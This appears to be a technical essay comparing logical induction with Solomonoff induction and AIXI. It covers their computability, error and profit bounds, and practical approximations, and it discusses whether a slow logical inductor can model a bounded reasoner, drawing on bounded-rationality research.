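AIXI is also harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that its standard form is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Successive approximations never establish that the values are equal, so an agent that follows the approximations may switch between the actions forever. A second problem is that the usual definition of value assumes the interaction never ends, and checking this is harder than the halting problem.

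Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by using a different definition of value and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit-computable. MarketMaker similarly accepts prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars, instead of searching for an exact fixed point.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) shows that the agent's goal matters too. It lets the agent pursue any continuous function of its history instead of a sum of rewards. An optimal policy still exists, but a program can't always approximate that policy's value from below. Some programs in the mixture stop printing after finitely many steps, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. The proof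 for the cases where a program can approximate the value from below requires a particular way of averaging, which corresponds to treating the missing probability as ignorance.

### How the three methods differ

| | Solomonoff induction | AIXI | LIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | probability of the next bit | an action | prices of mathematical sentences |
| What the experts do | predict the whole sequence | predict the results of every series of actions | place orders that depend on today's prices |
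| Logical knowledge | the output of every program, at no cost | the output of every program, at no cost | the proofs listed so far |
| Computability | limit-computable | limit-computable only to within a margin | computable on each day |
| Guarantee | finite total expected error for every computable process | highest expected reward on average over the mixture | no efficient trader exploits the prices |

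The difference in logical knowledge is the reason for having logical inductors. Suppose a program prints the digits of pi, and someone wants to know the 87,653rd. Solomonoff induction cannot express uncertainty about the output of a known program, because M is defined by what programs print. LIA can remain uncertain about the digit until it is proved.

LIA's experts also need much less information, since a trader can use one relation between sentences and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a series of groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true sentences in each group. A logical inductor learns to price each new group at a total of about 3 dollars, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

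### A logarithm against an inverse weight

Solomonoff's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the true process. LIA's profit bound for trader k with budget b is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is proportional to the inverse of that trader's weight.

| Weight of the expert | Limit on Solomonoff's total squared error | Limit on the trader's profit from LIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-20 | 6.9 | about $3.1 million |
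| 2^-100 | 35 | about $3.8 × 10^30 |
| 2^-1000 | 347 | about $3.2 × 10^301 |

The columns measure different things, but the gap between them comes from how each method weights its experts or traders. In Solomonoff's mixture, an expert's share of the total weight is multiplied by a factor greater than 1 whenever it forecasts better than the mixture. A share that starts at 2^-100 can double at most 100 times before it reaches 1, and by then the mixture agrees with the expert. TradingFirm never changes its weights, so a trader that always bets one dollar gains influence very slowly, if at all.

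A trader can make up for this by reinvesting. Suppose trader 100 starts with 1 dollar. Whenever a theorem's price is below 0.50, it bets all its money on the theorem and waits for the proof. Each bet at least doubles its money. The copy with a budget of 2 dollars can gain less than 3 × 2^102 dollars, so it can win at most 103 such bets. The limit on the number of mistakes is again logarithmic in the inverse weight.

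This improvement applies only to bets that the trader makes one after another. In Solomonoff's setting, the forecaster sees each bit before making the next forecast, so the bound covers every forecast. The limit of 103 bets, however, doesn't cover the theorems that LIA misprices while the trader waits for a proof.

### Domination of the universal semimeasure

Logical inductors can also predict observations. Add new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language of arithmetic, each of which may be true or false. A string such as 011 then corresponds to the sentence "b_1 is false, b_2 is true and b_3 is true". Let P(x) be the limiting price of the sentence for x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every string x,

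P(x) ≥ C × M(x)

M is called a universal semimeasure, and the theorem says that the limiting prices *dominate* it.

The proof uses traders that buy strings whose price is too low compared with M. Traders can't compute M, but they can compute lower bounds on it, and a string priced too low compared with a lower bound is also priced too low compared with M. Suppose a trader with 1 dollar buys only strings that cost less than a tenth of their lower bound. If it spends at least half its money, its shares pay more than 5 dollars on average, weighting strings by M. The shares must pay at least this average on some sequence of bits, and arithmetic doesn't rule out any sequence, so the trader gains more than 4 dollars in some plausible world. If the theorem were false, similar traders could make any multiple of their stake, and a combination of them would exploit the market.

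Solomonoff's guarantee therefore extends to the limiting prices, whose total expected squared error is at most (K × ln 2 + ln(1/C))/2. If C is 1/1000, for example, this bound is only about 3.5 higher than Solomonoff's.

M does not dominate P. M gives probability zero to the set of infinite strings whose kth bit matches the output of program k whenever that output is 0 or 1, while P gives this set a positive probability. No program can print any of these strings, but if M gave the set a positive probability, a program could compute one of them by a weighted majority vote. P also gives a positive probability to all the axioms of set theory being true together, much as M does for an endless run of black ravens. This is why conditioning M on one more axiom of arithmetic each day does not turn Solomonoff induction into a theory of logical uncertainty. The probability of the growing list of axioms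 tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may behave badly.

These results concern limiting prices, which no program can compute. *New paper* (2016), the announcement from the authors' institute, MIRI, omits this qualification and states that logical inductors dominate the universal semimeasure. To forecast bit 1,000, one would need the limiting prices of 1,000-bit strings, but on any given day LIA may still price all of them at zero. Even M is easier to use in one respect, because stopping its computation early leaves a guaranteed lower bound on M(x), whereas LIA's price for x on a given day guarantees nothing about P(x).

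### Is computability the real difference?

Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* contrasts Solomonoff's uncomputable algorithm with Garrabrant's computable one. A commenter objected that the contrast is misleading, because Solomonoff induction becomes computable if its programs have limited resources, and logical induction becomes uncomputable if its traders have no such limits.

The objection is correct. A mixture of predictors with polynomial clocks, like the ones on LIA's list of traders, is computable. Conversely, no computable market can withstand every computable trader, however slow the trader, because a trader could run the market's program and bet against it. With an oracle for the halting problem, LIA could determine which programs finish each day and include their orders. The resulting prices would be limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictions.

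The criterion allows every trader a limited profit, even one that knows all the answers, so prices in such a market would not jump to their final values after a single step.

When their experts are equally fast, the two methods are equally computable, but LIA takes much longer to run. A mixture of clocked predictors takes little longer than running the predictors themselves, while LIA must also find a fixed point and check plausible worlds. This extra work lets LIA learn relations between sentences whose truth nobody has settled.

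### What the impractical ideals have produced

Garrabrant and colleagues defend impractical algorithms by pointing to Solomonoff's influence. They note that his basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. MIRI's announcement goes further and credits Solomonoff induction with leading to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors.

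That history is doubtful, because Jean Ville was already mixing betting strategies in the 1930s and two of the best-known ensemble methods have other origins. Bagging came from a statistical technique for resampling data, and boosting came from a question in the theory of learning. A fairer test is to look at methods designed to approximate Solomonoff induction or AIXI.

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overestimate, and follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any program within these limits that has such a proof, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, so every extra bit of program length doubles the computation. *From AGI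 to ASI* (2026) likewise says that brute-force approximations in general need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

Speed priors give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In 2016, Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that a variant of it learns to predict any process whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. Their prior is computable in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time, so it is about as impractical as LIA.

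In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. It learned several small games from experience alone, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Leike and Hutter cite it as an impressive application of AIXI.

The program takes its overall design from AIXI, but two shortcuts from other work make it fast. First, instead of all programs, it uses only predictors that look at a limited number of recent bits. There are 458,330 ways to divide up the possible contexts of up to five bits, but context tree weighting, a data compression technique, averages over all of them by updating six stored entries for each new bit. Second, it plans as Go-playing programs do, by sampling possible futures instead of going through all of them.

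The newest approach trains neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) generates training data by running programs on universal computers, then trains networks to predict their output. This does not require computing M, because running random programs produces samples from a version of M with limited program lengths and running times. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data, although ordinary training methods may not find everything a network could in principle compute.

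*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of Solomonoff's guarantee holds for a trained network, which only approximates the ideal predictor. The network's error in a single environment can be much larger than its average error. For example, an environment with weight 2^-20 supplies about one in a million training sequences. A network could be completely wrong on those sequences while its average squared difference from the ideal stayed at about one in a million. More generally, an average squared difference of e allows a squared difference of up to e/w in an environment with weight w, so imperfect training can introduce a factor of 1/w that Solomonoff's bound avoids.

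### Descendants of logical induction

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must at least be limit-computable to guide practical research. LIA meets this condition because it is computable, but so does a useless procedure that assigns every sentence probability 0 until its proof appears. Monte Carlo AIXI succeeded because it used a class of experts that can be combined quickly.

Logical induction has led to further theory, including the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues and the market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, but no program based on it appears to have achieved results comparable to Monte Carlo AIXI's. Monte Carlo AIXI came about a decade after AIXI, and logical induction is now ten years old, so time alone doesn't explain the difference.

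A comparable algorithm derived from logical induction would need traders simple enough to combine quickly but still able to express useful relations between sentences. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's traders are easy to combine, but they can't compare today's prices of two sentences. Context tree weighting doesn't have this problem because its predictors never respond to one another.

Training a network to imitate LIA would also be harder than training one to imitate Solomonoff induction. Sampling from Solomonoff's mixture by running random programs takes little compute, but LIA's prices are fixed points, and producing even one day's prices as training data requires running LIA. A network could instead train on sentences whose truth is already known, but even if it learned to predict them with low average error, an efficient trader might still be able to exploit its prices.

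## Whether so slow an algorithm models a bounded reasoner

The logical induction criterion is meant for reasoners who can't work out every consequence of what they believe, but LIA doesn't seem very limited. In the earlier example with ten sentences, it may have to try 1.3 × 10^40 price lists on day 10, while the traders it must withstand all run in polynomial time. Whether LIA still models a bounded reasoner depends on which limits the model is supposed to capture.

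### A reasoner who has not done the sum

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but if the sum is a long row of ones, they have to count. The reasoner in their framework therefore writes down its beliefs each day, and only what it has written down counts as known. By this definition LIA is limited too, however fast its computer, because on any day there are infinitely many theorems it hasn't reached.

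The criterion also improves on earlier attempts to excuse this kind of ignorance. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence in 1950. In 1967, Hacking proposed another, which requires reasoners to respect an implication only once they have proved it. But Hacking's rule gives no guidance before the proof, so someone could assign probability 0.99 to "this digit of pi is a 7" for every remote digit without breaking it. The logical induction criterion rules this out in the long run, because an efficient trader could profit by selling shares in those claims.

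Limiting the bookmaker to polynomial time follows an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose 2013 essay on complexity and philosophy partly inspired the approach. He argued that questions about logical uncertainty can't be answered without complexity theory. A bookmaker who needs exponentially many steps to find a winning bet is not a practical threat.

The criterion applies to prices however they are produced, so one could also use it to judge a person, a committee or a neural network. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already replace the logically omniscient agents in economics, game theory and theoretical models of artificial reasoners. A theorist could then study agents who are unsure of each other's calculations without describing how they think.

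Lionel Levine suggests such a use in *Math for AI safety*, in which a program consults the price of "the other one cooperates". Levine presents logical induction as a precise way for a computationally bounded agent to update its confidence while proofs are still arriving. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Critch co-wrote, says that logical inductors avoid treating the result of a fixed calculation as if it were a random event, a common mistake in earlier models of bounded reasoners.

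### Limits on the reasoner or on its rivals

Economic models usually limit the agent they describe. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes two traditions. In the first, begun by Ariel Rubinstein, computation lowers the agent's utility. In the second, begun by Abraham Neyman, computation doesn't affect utility but is limited, typically by treating the agent as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Logical induction instead limits the reasoner's opponents and gives the reasoner more computing power every day, with no stated limit. Aaronson's argument therefore also counts against LIA, since exponentially long calculations are as impractical for the reasoner as for the bookmaker.

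Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors outpace deduction, but they measure this in days, and each of LIA's days takes a great deal of computation. In the earlier example with a 50-symbol alphabet, the list for day 10 holds every theorem with a proof of at most 10 characters. A program that used LIA's 1.3 × 10^40 attempts for that day to search for proofs instead could check every string of up to 23 characters. It would therefore find the proofs for day 23 in the time LIA takes to guess at them on day 10.

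Some proofs are too long even for that computer. Let f(n) be a computable number larger than the total steps LIA takes on the first n days, and consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof shorter than f(n) characters". If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and checking that proof would refute it in arithmetic. So if arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. It can also be proved in arithmetic by checking every shorter string, but writing down any proof takes longer than LIA takes to price the sentence.

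A short program can print one such sentence a day, so LIA's price for the day's sentence tends to 1. From some day on, though nobody can say which, LIA's prices are close to 1 for theorems that nobody could have proved in the same number of steps. LIA can therefore outpace deduction even when we count steps.

This doesn't answer the objection about LIA's rivals. A rival with the same computer and the same time could beat LIA, which is safe only because the definition gives traders much less time to compute.

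Defenders can reply that every logical inductor needs more running time than its traders. This justifies some extra time, but not necessarily as much as LIA uses. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues needs only a little extra, although it meets a different standard.

In other settings, a reasoner can resist equally powerful rivals by keeping a secret. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a tennis player who wants to serve left or right unpredictably. The server can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the server needs no more computing power than the receiver, as long as the receiver doesn't know the short string. A logical inductor has no such protection, because its prices are computable and the traders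 include programs that contain a copy of its code.

### Paying for thought

Halpern and Pass also use a game to illustrate a theory that includes computing costs. A player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or give up. A right answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000 dollars, and giving up earns 1 dollar. Under traditional game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, but most people would give up once the number got long enough.

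Suppose the player has a test that takes n^6 steps for an n-digit number, and each step costs a billionth of a dollar. The test costs a tenth of a cent for a 10-digit number and 89 cents for a 31-digit number. For 32 digits it costs 1.07 dollars, which is more than the extra dollar for a right answer, so the player should give up on numbers with 32 or more digits.

An agent who used a logical inductor's prices would give up on different questions. If the inductor prices "this number is prime" for an n-digit number on day n, its prices tend to the truth, because an efficient trader can test whether the number is prime. The agent would then, from some day on, answer every day, as in traditional game theory. It would give up only on questions that no efficient trader can predict well, such as, perhaps, whether the number has an even number of prime factors. With these payoffs, answering "yes"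 is better than giving up only at a price above 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999.

If each attempt cost a billionth of a dollar, the search for prices in the ten-sentence example could cost more than 10^31 dollars.

For decades, economists have treated thinking as a scarce resource. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), John Conlisk argued for bounded rationality in 1996 partly on the grounds that deliberation is scarce. In 2000, Roy Radner counted computation, observation, memory, communication and delay among the relevant costs. I. J. Good had earlier defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected benefit after subtracting the costs of deliberation.

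Garrabrant and colleagues' list of desirable properties includes two that relate to this concern, and they say LIA has neither. *Decision rationality* means a reasoner can focus on the claims that matter for a decision and spend only enough effort to make the right choice clear. *Efficiency* means the algorithm runs fast enough to be useful in practice. LIA also has no rule for deciding when to stop computing.

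Such a rule has to take into account an agent's beliefs about how long its own future calculations will take. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a safe contains a secret number worth a million dollars, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The standard calculation gives no value to learning the first 20 digits, because they provide no information about the secret number. But they are valuable because, at one attempt per second, they reduce the time needed to try all combinations from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

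Logical inductors might help here, because they can assign probabilities to claims about running times and about their own future probabilities. The separate program that Garrabrant and colleagues propose for choosing what to compute could use these probabilities, though they call the idea speculative. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such schemes face a general difficulty, because choosing the best calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

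Theories that explicitly count computation against an agent's utility are also incomplete. Halpern and Pass lower a player's utility for running a program but not for finding out which program is best, which they consider appropriate for players with enough experience of the available programs. Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption by letting agents be unsure how long a program will take or whether its answer is right. Their agents may give positive probability to mathematically impossible situations, such as one in which a composite number is prime. These situations resemble the plausible worlds of logical induction, but the theory doesn't specify which probabilities a sensible agent should give them. The logical induction criterion would fill part of this gap if someone could produce the prices with little computation.

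### Predicting where a reasoner will fail

A model of bounded reasoning should also predict mistakes. *ARCHES* compares two law students who fail an exam. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, so the failure probably reflects a lack of ability, while the other is known to have an excellent memory and to read fast, so a lack of motivation is more likely. To draw such conclusions about an AI system or a person, we need to know what they could have done with their resources.

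The theory of logical inductors sets no upper limit on an inductor's ability. Changing finitely many of its answers doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor, so we can't infer anything about its computing power from a wrong answer to a particular question on a particular day.

Models with costs do better here. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, a person has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and can read any number of independent hints. Suppose each hint is right 70 percent of the time, a right guess is worth 1 dollar, each hint costs 3 cents to read, and the person decides in advance how many to read:

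| Hints read | Chance of guessing right | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | $0.670 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $0.694 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $0.687 |
| 7 | 87.4% | $0.664 |

The best policy is to read three hints and ignore the rest, given the penalty for reading each one, though an observer might call this a bias towards first impressions. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives a similar explanation of people's tendency to stick with what they already have.

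The same approach explains some cooperation. Standard theory predicts that two people who play a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds will defect in every round. But if one player loses more by keeping track of the round number than they would gain by betraying the other in the last round, that player can do best by cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left.

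Replacing the omniscient agents in these models with logical inductors would not produce either effect, because a logical inductor incurs no penalty for reading a hint or counting rounds. It can be uncertain about hard mathematics, so it suits models in which that uncertainty matters. As a general description of people with limited time and memory, it omits the limits that explain most of their behavior.

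The lack of deadlines is a related objection. Mercier and colleagues point out that scientists rely on long-run results in statistics only where the rate of convergence is reasonable. After 10,000 coin tosses, for example, the standard error of the observed share of heads is at most half a percentage point. They are criticizing probabilities that are computable only in the limit, but the objection applies equally to LIA's prices.

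Part of this objection would apply to any computable reasoner whose confidence tends to certainty for theorems and only for theorems, because the proof that LIA has no computable deadline for all theorems uses only these properties. It is therefore unfair to blame LIA for lacking such a deadline. But the criterion also provides no deadlines for narrower classes of questions, such as calculations of known length, where asking for them is reasonable.

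### Theories by brute force

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors find their theories "by sheer brute force", going through all polynomial-time methods of detecting patterns. They say this when discussing the problem of old evidence, which Mercury's orbit illustrates. Astronomers had long known that the orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and when Einstein's theory explained the shift, scientists counted this as strong support. An ideal Bayesian would have considered Einstein's theory from the start and taken the evidence into account as soon as it arrived.

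LIA is a little closer to the human case, because new traders keep joining. But TradingFirm gives a new trader no extra weight for patterns the trader would have detected if it had joined earlier. The trader's own program has to take account of the earlier evidence, for instance by testing several rules on the theorems proved so far and betting on the most successful one. LIA can therefore use old evidence, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes up with a good theory, as Einstein did after years of work.

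Defenders of the criterion can point out that the slowness is specific to LIA, and that another algorithm might meet the criterion by searching more cleverly. This is a good defence of the criterion, but it doesn't support using LIA itself as a model of how a limited mind works.

### Must a reasoner be able to meet the standard?

Much of the dispute is about whether a standard of rationality has to be attainable by the agents it applies to. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, judged decisions relative to the decision-maker's limits. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which applies this view to AI agents, whether an agent behaved correctly may depend on the information, time and resources it had when it decided.

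Russell and Subramanian call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program that does best in its environment among all the programs its machine can run, so the standard is attainable by definition. They contrast this with *calculative rationality*, which requires only that the agent eventually find the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A chess program can meet that requirement and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. Cognitive scientists apply an idea similar to bounded optimality to people in *resource-rational analysis*, which explains human judgment as a good use of limited mental resources.

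The standards differ in who can meet them:

| Standard | Requirement | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical coherence, for arithmetic | no bookmaker can guarantee a profit | no program |
| Logical induction criterion | no efficient trader exploits the prices | some programs, all slower than polynomial time |
| Hacking's rule | respect the implications you have proved | anyone who keeps track of them |
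| Bounded optimality | run the best program for your machine | every machine, if someone can find the program |

Bounded optimality and the logical induction criterion conflict for a machine that must answer in polynomial time. The best program the machine can run meets the first standard, but any program it could use to price all sentences can be exploited by an efficient trader and so fails the second. Supporters of bounded optimality can say that being exploitable is then no fault, because the machine has no alternative. Supporters of the criterion can say that a fast program can still find a pattern of errors in the prices, and that a standard should identify such errors even in a reasoner that can't avoid them all.

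Philosophers have written little about logical induction that would help settle this. Mercier and colleagues don't discuss it, but they ask for something similar, a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest allowing worlds that aren't fully consistent, as long as the reasoner draws simple conclusions such as B from "A" and "if A then B". The plausible worlds in logical induction already work this way. However, logical induction produces a sequence of prices rather than the single function they want.

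The conflict is less sharp if we distinguish individual errors from the whole set. Suppose a trader exploits a fast market by running the market's program and betting on sentences about the market's prices. A second fast market can run the same program and price those sentences correctly, which protects it from this trader, but another trader can exploit it through sentences about its own prices. A fast reasoner can therefore correct any particular error of this kind once someone points it out, but it can never be free of all of them. It is reasonable to criticize such a reasoner for an error that a known trader exploits and to expect a correction, but much less reasonable to call it irrational merely because some efficient trader could exploit it, since that is true of every reasoner that fast.
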